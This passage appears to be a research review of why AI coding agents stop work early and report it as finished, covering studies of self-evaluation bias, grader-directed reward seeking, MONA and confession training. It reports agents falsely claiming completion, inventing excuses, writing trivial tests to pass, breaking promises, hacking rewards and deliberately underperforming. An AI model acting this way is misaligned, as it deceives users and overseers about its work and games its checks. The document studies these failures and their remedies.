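But the two results are closer than they look. A difference of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Stated authorship may therefore have a small effect in both cases. It may also influence judgments of taste more than judgments of whether code works, for which the judge has firmer evidence.

### Defending an early answer

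Older chatbots often gave an answer first and explained it afterwards. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues built three sets of questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered them wrongly and then supported their answers with false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. So the models made claims they could recognise as false, apparently because they had already committed to an answer.

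*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer, small open-weight models. An unsupported claim was more likely to follow another unsupported claim than a supported one, even after controlling for topic difficulty. This correlation doesn't show that the earlier claim caused the later one, because both may result from gaps in the model's knowledge of that part of the topic.

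Reasoning models often keep working after they reach an answer, which gives them more opportunity to catch an early mistake. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight of them on mathematics problems. More than 90% of the re-examinations confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reasoning after the first answer used between 17% and 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Many of the first answers were correct, so the high confirmation rate could reflect accurate checking as well as a tendency to stick with an answer.

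Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran a more controlled test by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. The model corrected the error when it came from the user, but ended its turn without comment when the error was in its own reply. Tsui measures the difference like this:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

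For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error, but only 28% when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Such a small change would probably not have worked so well if the models had been firmly committed to their errors. Tsui attributes the failure to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself, so the model continues from its error as if it were correct.

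The error's position may also explain part of the effect. An error in the model's reply comes partway through its turn, while one in the user's message comes before that turn begins, and this design can't separate position from authorship. The models also hadn't made these errors themselves, because Tsui inserted them. When Tsui attributed to the user errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, whoever they were attributed to.

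Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, came closer to testing the effect of a model's own choice in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave them advice supposedly from another model of stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. In some runs the model could see its first answer, and in others the experimenters hid it.

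Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When it received advice contradicting that answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, the rates were almost the same whether they showed it (33.2%) or hid it (31.3%). Gemma therefore gave its first answer extra weight because the answer appeared to be its own.

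When experimenters replaced Gemma's correct first answer with a wrong one on an easy task about even numbers, it rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. It changed its answer only 8.8% of the time when they left the correct one in place, so it was not just copying what it saw. The bias therefore matters most when the model is unsure, and clear evidence of a mistake can overcome it.

### Putting more money into a failing choice

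A biased opinion of past work doesn't necessarily make a model continue with it. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's experiment to test OpenAI's o4-mini for escalation of commitment to a failing choice, running 6,500 trials across four studies.

In the first study, the model played a financial executive. In half of the trials, it gave $10 million to one of two company divisions, and in the other half, a predecessor had already done so. The model then learned how that division had done over five years and split another $20 million between the two. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

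| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from its own failing choice slightly more readily than from a predecessor's, which is the opposite of escalation. In 500 trials it never gave its failing division more than $8 million. However, when the model had made the first choice, the prompt also included a warning that its job depended on sound judgement, which may have made it more careful.

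In the second study, o4-mini advised an executive and never supported putting more money into a failing division. But it supported moving money out of a successful division 85.8% of the time and out of a failing one only 12.6% of the time. A model weighing costs and benefits would do the reverse, so this study provides little evidence about escalation.

The model did escalate under some conditions. In the third study, two copies of o4-mini discussed a failing investment over three rounds of messages. Pairs of equals escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. Two equals may talk each other into a shared position, but the reported figures call for caution. Barkett and colleagues give the average share of money going to one of the divisions as 0.992 for the equal pairs and 0.462 for the unequal ones. The two groups were almost the same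 size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the reported figure is 0.487.

In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive with a personal stake in a declining division. The executive had championed the division for over two decades, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

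Role-play probably explains this result. The model had made no earlier choice, so it had no commitment of its own to escalate. The prompt described a person with strong reasons to keep the division alive, and the options added a financial one. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, not with what the model would do as an executive with no ties to either division. The study shows that o4-mini will act out an attachment described in a prompt, but it doesn't show that the model forms attachments of its own.

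Other models may behave differently. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases and found each bias in at least some of them. *CogBias* (2026) cites it as showing that models recommend continuing failing projects when the prompt mentions money already spent. But the model may not have decided to spend that money, so the finding doesn't show that models stick to their own decisions.

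### When someone tells the model to be consistent

Models that abandon a bad course when left alone may continue it under instruction. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which somebody had already taken several harmful steps. Each model then chose the next step from two safe options and two harmful ones.

With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful option. When the instructions also told them to stay consistent with the earlier steps, they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The instruction had little effect by itself. When all the earlier steps were safe, no model chose a harmful option more than 8% of the time.

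The other models varied. Some of the smallest, including GPT-5.4 nano, mostly chose safe options even under the instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview continued the harmful course in 76% of scenarios without the instruction, although this fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options. Some models therefore tend to continue whatever came before. But Rodríguez Salgado had written the earlier steps, so the models were continuing a course they hadn't chosen.

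Developers often instruct agents to follow a plan, and this could have a similar effect. An agent might notice that its plan lists only eight of the 12 callers and add the other four, but with an instruction in the harness to stick to the plan, it may update the eight and stop. It would then be obeying the instruction, so a counterfactual test should vary the instruction as well as the plan. If the agent stops at eight only when told to follow its plan, the remedy is to change the instruction.

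Real agents may be less obedient than this suggests. *History Anchors* tested single decisions, with the models' private reasoning switched off where possible, whereas a working agent has many chances to reconsider. When Liu and colleagues told coding agents to patch a bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce it first. Pushing agents to follow a plan can also help when the plan is sound. Reminding them of the standard plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models.

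### Is there a general drive to honour commitments?

*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) offers the best evidence that models have a drive to be consistent. The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked for its true attitude towards him and urged it to ignore the essay. They either told it that it could choose which essay to write, while hinting at the one they needed, or told it which one to write. People tend to shift their views further towards what they wrote when they believe they chose to write it, and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. It may have learned this pattern from human writing without having any drive to be consistent. The experiment also measured what the model said about its attitudes, not whether it stuck to a course of action.

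An explicit commitment changed an agent's behaviour only modestly in Mehta and Datta (2026), *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They told an agent running Llama-3.1-70B to commit to a reasoning strategy partway through a search task. In comparison runs, they added neutral text of the same length or nothing. The number of steps varied 28% less from run to run with the commitment than with the neutral text, but the difference between the commitment and adding nothing was not statistically significant. Accuracy was between 90% and 92% in all three conditions. Committing may have made the agent a little steadier, but there is no sign that it made the agent stick to wrong answers.

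Models also give way too easily when someone contradicts them. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's changes in confidence with those of an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends option A. The ideal confidence in B is then

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

The ideal reasoner becomes less sure but keeps its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, contradictory advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. A change of that size would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, so Gemma would switch to A. Even when Gemma could see its answer, the advice counted for twice as much as it should have, after the analysis removed the boost from seeing the answer. A model with a strong general drive to stay consistent would be expected to give such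 advice too little weight.

The evidence that models judge their own work too favourably is much stronger. It comes from experiments on code, factual questions and simple arithmetic that changed only how the conversation presented the content. An agent that has updated eight of 12 callers may therefore be too quick to accept its work as complete. But these experiments give little reason to think that it stopped at eight because it had committed to its plan.

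## Why would training produce this behaviour?

The agent may have stopped at eight callers because of something it learned in training, rather than because of its plan. Graders can't always tell finished work from work that only looks finished, so reinforcement learning may reward both. An agent could also have learned to stop before its context window fills up, or picked up the habit of leaving things for "phase two" from human writing. Or it may lose track of what the user asked for.

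### Work that looks finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on hard tasks that agents carried out for long periods without supervision. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left part of the work undone and then claimed to have finished. Its final message tended to be a long list of what it had done, sometimes with ticks, that played down or omitted the gaps.

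The agent typically skipped the harder parts, where it was more likely to fail and where a program couldn't easily check the result. When a reviewing model pointed out a gap, the agent would call the missing part future work or a documented limitation, or blame a time limit that didn't exist. But when Greenblatt asked the agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it would immediately say it hadn't.

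In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something slow. The agent wrote a plan that clearly stated this goal and included tests. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions, but left the program using the old ones and didn't test the new ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, it called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The agent fell short of its plan as well as the task, so the plan can't have been its target.

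Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. On this account, the tendency is a patchwork of habits that training has rewarded, such as skipping a part that might visibly fail and not mentioning it, rather than the pursuit of a single goal. If agents have learned to associate failing tests with low reward, that would also explain why they avoid testing a program from end to end. The evidence is one user's impressions, without counts, and Greenblatt expects the problems to be much rarer in closely supervised, ordinary programming.

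### How a grader can reward a shorter plan

The agent in the earlier example has 12 callers to update. Eight are easy, and it can manage the other four only half the time. A grader reads the final report, picks one of the items the agent has ticked and checks it in the code. If the agent claims completion, it earns 1 point if that item is sound and 0 if it isn't. If it admits that four callers remain, it earns 0.6.

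| What the agent does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Updates eight and admits that four remain | 0.60 |
| Updates eight and ticks all 12 | 8/12 × 1 = 0.67 |
| Tries all 12 and admits any gap | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 |
| Plans eight, updates eight and ticks all eight | 1.00 |
| Tries all 12, but ticks only eight if the rest fail | 1.00 |

After the same amount of work, the inflated list of 12 earns slightly more than the honest report. The short plan earns even more, because every tick on it is true. The grader would have to look for callers missing from the report to catch the omission. The last two rows tie, so this grader gives no extra reward for attempting the four hard callers. Any penalty for extra steps then makes skipping them the best strategy.

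Training can turn this advantage into a habit, even if the model never reasons about the grader. Suppose that at the start of training, 10% of attempts use the short plan, 60% try everything and admit any gap, and 30% update eight and admit the rest. If each round of training multiplies every strategy's share by its reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%, the short plan accounts for about 60% of attempts after ten rounds.

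The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes the same process. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait z in one round is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here w is the factor by which selection multiplies each attempt's share, and w̄ is the average of w. In this example, w is the attempt's reward. If z is 1 for attempts with the short plan and 0 for the others, the first round gives 0.024 / 0.76 ≈ 0.032, so the share rises from 10% to about 13%. Only the correlation with reward matters, so a trait can spread without raising reward itself if it tends to accompany something that does. For example, if thorough reports happen to contain more ticks, rewarding thoroughness will also produce more ticks.

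*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers tracked features of the model's internal activity in a layer that training couldn't alter. Over 20 updates, the equation accurately accounted for how common those features became. This supports the equation as a description of training, but the experiment didn't involve plans or completion claims.

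*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which grading went wrong. Rosu and Wang trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours and report what it found. They first scored each investigation by itself, and under the two reward schemes they used, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to describe conclusions it hadn't established. The auditor exaggerated problems rather than progress, but it had still learned to get better scores for its reports without investigating any better.

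### Working to a guess about the grader

A model can learn the short plan without any concept of a grader. A reward seeker has that concept, so its behaviour should change if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this prediction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training.

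The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another the reverse. This conflict matters because a model trained only on documents about the grader's preference may reasonably assume that users share it. The researchers also avoided stating the preference in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise that as a test.

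Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and later had to choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task. A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded than the early copy's did. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

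Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in the training run and on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short Python problems but weaker on ordinary programming exercises with tools, which are closest to the work this report covers.

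The researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please a known authority, and it mostly identified the right authority. But the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers suggest that this model hadn't fully learned its role and that the underlying model already favoured the grader.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared public versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't reproduce the o3 finding. That finding may therefore depend on how developers train a model and for how long, so it would be unsafe to assume that every coding agent is a reward seeker.

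Other models show signs of it, however. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

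Fu, the practitioner who described agents choosing easy tests for an imagined grader, cites an OpenAI study of a training run aimed only at capability. During the run, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, but stayed at zero on capability tests. If a model doesn't think about being tested while it does ordinary work, reward seeking is a less likely explanation for what it leaves undone in that work. However, it might still be guided by thoughts about a grader that it doesn't write down.

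### Why would a general strategy spread?

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward seeking is one of these strategies, so varied training could favour it even when a simple habit would earn the same reward.

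Suppose a training run has 1,000 attempts, split evenly between kinds of task. With 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets 100 attempts of practice. With 100 kinds, it gets 10. The strategy "work out what the grader checks and satisfy that" applies to every task, so it gets 1,000 attempts of practice in both cases. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, puts this idea into equations. Each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a local habit, and both improve with practice. Reward seeking takes over when it starts with an advantage or improves faster, and when what the model learns on one task carries over to others. The rarer reward seeking is at the start, the more kinds of task training must include for it to take over.

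The toy model depends on strong assumptions. It treats every attempt as either reward seeking or not, and it assumes that getting better at the local habit doesn't help the reward-seeking strategy. One reader objected that thinking about the grader should count as extra work. If a reward seeker still needs the local skill to do each task, improving that skill alone may be easier.

Like reward seeking, doing everything the user asked for works on every kind of task, so a variety of tasks alone doesn't favour reward seeking over diligence. Which one training favours depends on the grading. If graders can't tell a finished job from a convincing report of one, training will favour whichever takes less work.

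### Limits on length and habits from human writing

An agent may also stop early because training punished long attempts. Developers sometimes deduct reward for length, and an attempt that overruns the context window may fail altogether if the training software can't compact its history. In the 12-caller example, trying all 12 and then ticking only what worked would normally have an expected reward of 1.00. A 10% chance of overrunning and scoring zero would cut that to 0.90, while the short plan would still earn 1.00.

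Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 finish just before it ran out of context, as this explanation predicts. However, Anthropic reported that the model had largely stopped cutting work short near its limit, though Anthropic may have been watching different tasks. Opus 4.6 has a context window of a million tokens but tended to cut work short at around 500,000 to 700,000. If the limit were the only cause, it should have kept working, so training may also have taught it to avoid long attempts. Other agents, such as Qwen3.6-27B, don't seem to rush, and keep working after their tests pass.

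A penalty for length can explain some of the early stopping, but it gives an agent no reason to hide what it left out, because admitting the gap takes only a sentence. Greenblatt notes that the model never explained that it had rushed. The misleading report must therefore have another cause, such as a grader that marks down admissions.

Part of this behaviour could come from imitating people. In project documents, people divide work into phases, blame deadlines and end with a section on future work. A model that learned from these documents may write the same way, whatever its graders reward. Imitation accounts for the excuse about nonexistent time limits better than the other explanations do, since a model has little other reason to invent a deadline. It may also explain where short plans come from, before later training makes them more common.

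But when people leave something for future work, they usually admit that it is unfinished, whereas these agents said the job was done. Imitation of human writing also can't explain why o3 became more sensitive to the grader during training, because the early and late copies had both learned from human writing before the run began. Researchers could test how much imitation contributes by giving the same long tasks to versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, such as the public versions of Olmo 3. If the phases and excuses are equally common in both, they probably came from human writing.

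### Ability or motive?

The remaining possibility is that agents try to complete the task but fail. A long, loosely specified task has many requirements, and an agent may forget some of them or misunderstand what would count as finished. These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Admits the gap when asked? | What does it skip? | Do newer models improve? |
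|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking apparent success | Yes, if denial would now look worse | Parts that are hard to check | Mainly on work that is easy to check |
| Reward seeking | Yes, if it thinks honesty now pays | Parts it thinks the grader ignores | Not unless training changes |
| Limits on length | Yes | Whatever comes last or takes longest | Yes, if they have more room |
| Imitation of people | Probably | Parts that people usually postpone | No clear prediction |
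| Limited ability | Yes, once it looks again | The hardest parts | Yes |

An agent's admission that its work is unfinished rules out a determined attempt to deceive, but leaves most other explanations open. Greenblatt takes the quick admission as a sign that the model may have known at some level that it hadn't finished. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt asked about the computers, the agent knew about the failure. That information had been available when it reported success, which counts against simple ignorance. However, a question can draw an agent's attention to something it had overlooked, and models tend to judge their own work too favourably, so the agent may have passed over the errors without intending to hide them.

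Asking an agent for its motive doesn't help much. When Greenblatt questioned one about its imaginary time constraints, it said it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt gives this answer little weight, because a model's insight into its own reasons may be no better than another model's reading of the same transcript.

The skipped work is also ambiguous evidence, because Greenblatt's agents skipped parts that were both hard to do and hard to check. A weak agent would skip them because they are hard to do, while a success-seeking agent would skip them because they are hard to check. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving agents equally hard parts and making only some of them easy to check.

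There is a good case that limited ability is the main problem. In developers' own sessions and in feature-building benchmarks, many failures came from agents that did real work but misread the request or misjudged the result. Greenblatt accepts that many of the examples might be innocent mistakes that more capable models would avoid. People in large organisations also forget requirements and describe their work too favourably, and this can be explained without a theory of how they were trained.

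But agents' mistakes mostly make their work look better than it is, as the false reports in *AgentSWE* did. Agents also tend to defend bad work after someone points out the fault. When a reviewer noted that an experiment didn't do what the instructions required, Greenblatt's agents were reluctant to remove it and would invent a use for it, such as calling it a control. Misunderstanding the instructions could explain why the agents ran the wrong experiment, but not why they kept finding reasons to include it.

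The o3 experiment is stronger evidence that motive can matter, because it compared copies of the same model on the same task. The two late copies held different beliefs about the grader and leadership, and one broke its promise nearly ten times as often as the other. However, the experiment tested whether they would break a promise, not whether they would finish a long job.

Perhaps ability mostly determines where an agent falls short, and training mostly determines how it reports the shortfall. The file-review experiments fit this, since subagents helped agents finish more reviews but didn't make them more candid about the ones they left unfinished.

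Højmark and colleagues' method could test this directly. One copy of a model would learn that graders read only the final report, and another that graders inspect the log. Both would then review the same 240 proofs. If the first copy opened fewer files, its beliefs about the grader would be reducing the work it did. If both opened the same number but the first claimed to have done more, those beliefs would be affecting only the report. If the copies opened the same number of files and made similar claims, ability or ingrained habit would be the better explanation.

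### Is the problem going away?

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to getting useful work from models, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. The forecast covers tasks as hard for future models as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt was more confident that agents would get better at finishing tasks than that they would stop overselling. Greenblatt also thought similar problems were very likely to persist on work that is very hard to check, such as research questions on which experts disagree.

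The trend was already mixed at the time. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, though Greenblatt attributed this mostly to its larger context window. It also seemed to cheat more, and on some kinds of task it cheated well over half the time, but it was attempting harder work. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called its best-aligned model so far, still hacked the reward on about 20% of impossible tasks when told not to, much like its predecessors.

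The problem shows little sign of disappearing in later evidence. Fu found that stopping early after an easy test tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable, although this too is one person's experience without counts. Claude Opus 5 did better than the other models in the file reviews, as did Claude Opus 5.5 in the multi-hour programming tasks, but both still often made their work look more complete than it was.

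These results can't show how much models have improved since Opus 4.5, because the researchers deliberately chose demanding tasks. Even so, with four months left, the problem looks unlikely to be virtually gone by April 2027. The 70% forecast is harder to judge, because models may do much better on the jobs Opus 4.5 left unfinished but fall short in the same way on harder jobs that users give them.

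## Which changes in training reduce it?

If training has taught agents to produce work that only looks finished, developers can try rewarding something else. Some changes they have tried affect the work itself, and others affect only the report. The difference matters because an agent can honestly report that it stopped after eight of the 12 callers.

### Taking the reward out of an easy test

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the closest experiment, which trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve short Python problems in two steps. The agent first wrote ten tests. Another model scored each test on whether the input was valid and the expected answer correct, but not on how much of the problem the tests covered. The agent then wrote the program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. Held-out tests showed whether the program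 worked, but their results were not used in training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for later rewards as well as its own, so in this experiment the agent's choice of tests earned credit for its program's later score on them. Suppose accurate tests earn 0.1 whether they are thorough or trivial, and the agent's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Thorough tests then earn 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 in total, and trivial ones earn 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1.

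After about 500 training steps, the agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its programs usually returned a constant. The agent scored well on its own tests and badly on the held-out ones.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes which rewards count towards each action:

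Ordinary training: maximise r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …

MONA: maximise r_i^I + r_i^A

Here r_i is the reward for step i, and γ is a discount on later rewards. MONA splits the reward for a step into an immediate part, r_i^I, and an approval part, r_i^A, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. What actually happens after the step doesn't affect its reward. The researchers implemented this by splitting each run into single steps and training on each one separately.

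In the example above, thorough and trivial tests now both earn 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by writing trivial ones. Farquhar and colleagues gave both agents the same scores and changed only how training assigned credit for them. Averaged over ten training runs each, the MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary agent on its own tests but higher on the held-out ones. Both agents tried trivial tests during training, but only the ordinary agent learned to rely on them.

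The agents' tests began to differ before the cheating was obvious. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a string. After 300 to 400 steps, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

MONA therefore changed the agent's work by making its tests fit the task better. The agent still wrote its code with those tests in view. MONA did not reward thoroughness, since the scoring model would have given ten trivial tests full marks. The broader tests presumably came from habits the model already had, which ordinary training wore away. An overseer that also scored coverage would give the agent a reason to test more.

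The researchers also started training in an unusual way, by telling Gemini that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They did this because Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much. They think the instruction affected what the model tried during training.

The same method might work for plans. An overseer could score a plan on how well it covers the request, and the agent would get no credit for ticking off the items later. A plan that listed only eight of the 12 callers would then earn no extra credit for being easy to complete. The experiment covered only tests, so this is an extrapolation.

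### What short-sighted training costs

MONA works only against tricks that need more than one step. In the coding experiment, the agent could still have cheated in the second step alone by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A false completion claim also takes only one step. If a grader rewards the agent for ending with "done", the agent earns that reward immediately, and MONA does not prevent this.

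The overseer must also judge an action before seeing how it turns out. In another experiment, an agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan. Nationality predicted the right answer in the training data, and an agent trained without MONA learned to hint at it through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this when the overseer's score depended only on the summary. The hints came back when the score depended on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. By the same logic, an overseer who scored a plan by how many of its items the agent later completed would reward short plans again.

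An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which in 2016 made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. A coding agent might do odd preparatory work that helps 50 steps later, but MONA would reward it only if the overseer saw the point. The researchers developed MONA for future systems whose cheating people might be unable to detect. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

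Follow-up work has mostly used a much simpler setting. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a small grid world from the original paper. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can score with a second by blocking a camera. In the data released with the original paper, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA. Those results relied on an overseer with perfect foresight, which Heath replaced with models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. With the best of these models, the agent still never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the original overseer.

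An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and thinks they had not learned enough. The evidence that MONA could work for long coding tasks therefore comes mainly from an experiment with two steps.

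### A separate reward for admitting faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists everything the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

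*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the confession should be rewarded separately from the answer. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a cheat has a 50% chance. The confession's grader accepts a false denial half the time, but accepts an honest account 80% of the time because it is easier to support with evidence. The table shows the expected total reward when the two rewards are separate, and when admitting to cheating forfeits the reward for the answer.

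| What the model does | Separate rewards | Admission forfeits the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tries properly and reports honestly | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |

Confession training gives a model no reason to do better work, because cheating still earns more reward than an honest attempt. If the model loses its task reward when it admits to cheating, it gets the most reward by cheating and denying it, and if the confession is rewarded separately, it gets the most by cheating and admitting it. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

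On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess an average of 4.4% of the time. This figure appears to be a share of all responses, not just those where the model broke an instruction. If it broke instructions in a fifth of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports the argument that honesty is the easier option. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, such as a chef's letter that alternated between 12-word and 18-word sentences. The grader counted badly, and the model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length. The grader accepted more and more of these small completion claims as training went on. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed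 nearly all of the model's failures.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective instead of saying it was unsure. The confessions seemed to get worse on one test, where the prompt said that OpenAI would not deploy a model that scored above 50% and some models gave wrong answers on purpose. In the cases that Barak and colleagues inspected, the model usually admitted the wrong answers after training, but not that it had been trying to keep its score down.

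### When the agent doesn't know it failed

Nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This seriously limits the use of confessions for coding agents, because most of the false claims that Yang and colleagues found in developers' sessions came from agents that had done real work and misjudged the result. Confessions should work better in cases like the deleted integration test, where the agent had noted the deletion in its reasoning just before writing its report.

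Another weak point is that the agent's list of objectives may be incomplete. An agent that plans for eight callers when there are 12 may list "update the eight callers" as its objective and honestly mark it as met. OpenAI's grader checks whether the list is complete, which should help if the grader can see all 12 callers. But Barak and colleagues accept that a model may answer honestly about the faults it is asked about and never mention the others.

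Confession training also leaves the model's ordinary reports unchanged. OpenAI found that the model sometimes admitted in the confession what it had hidden in its answer, so a user who read only the answer would still be misled. Someone has to request the confession and act on it. Greenblatt's agents often admitted unfinished work as soon as somebody asked, so asking may achieve part of the effect without this training. The training gives the model an incentive to answer accurately even when the answer reflects badly on its work.

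### What developers report in their system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on Claude Haiku 4.5's tests and some of its training, calls the problem "laziness", meaning that the model stops too soon, gives incomplete answers or cuts corners. Agents were running into the limits of their context windows more often during reinforcement learning, so Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of the window it had used. The model learned to wrap up when the limit was near and otherwise to keep working.

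This training changes the work and targets the mistaken belief behind context anxiety. Anthropic found it effective in combination with other changes, but the card's description of the method includes no rates, so the effect of this change alone is unknown.

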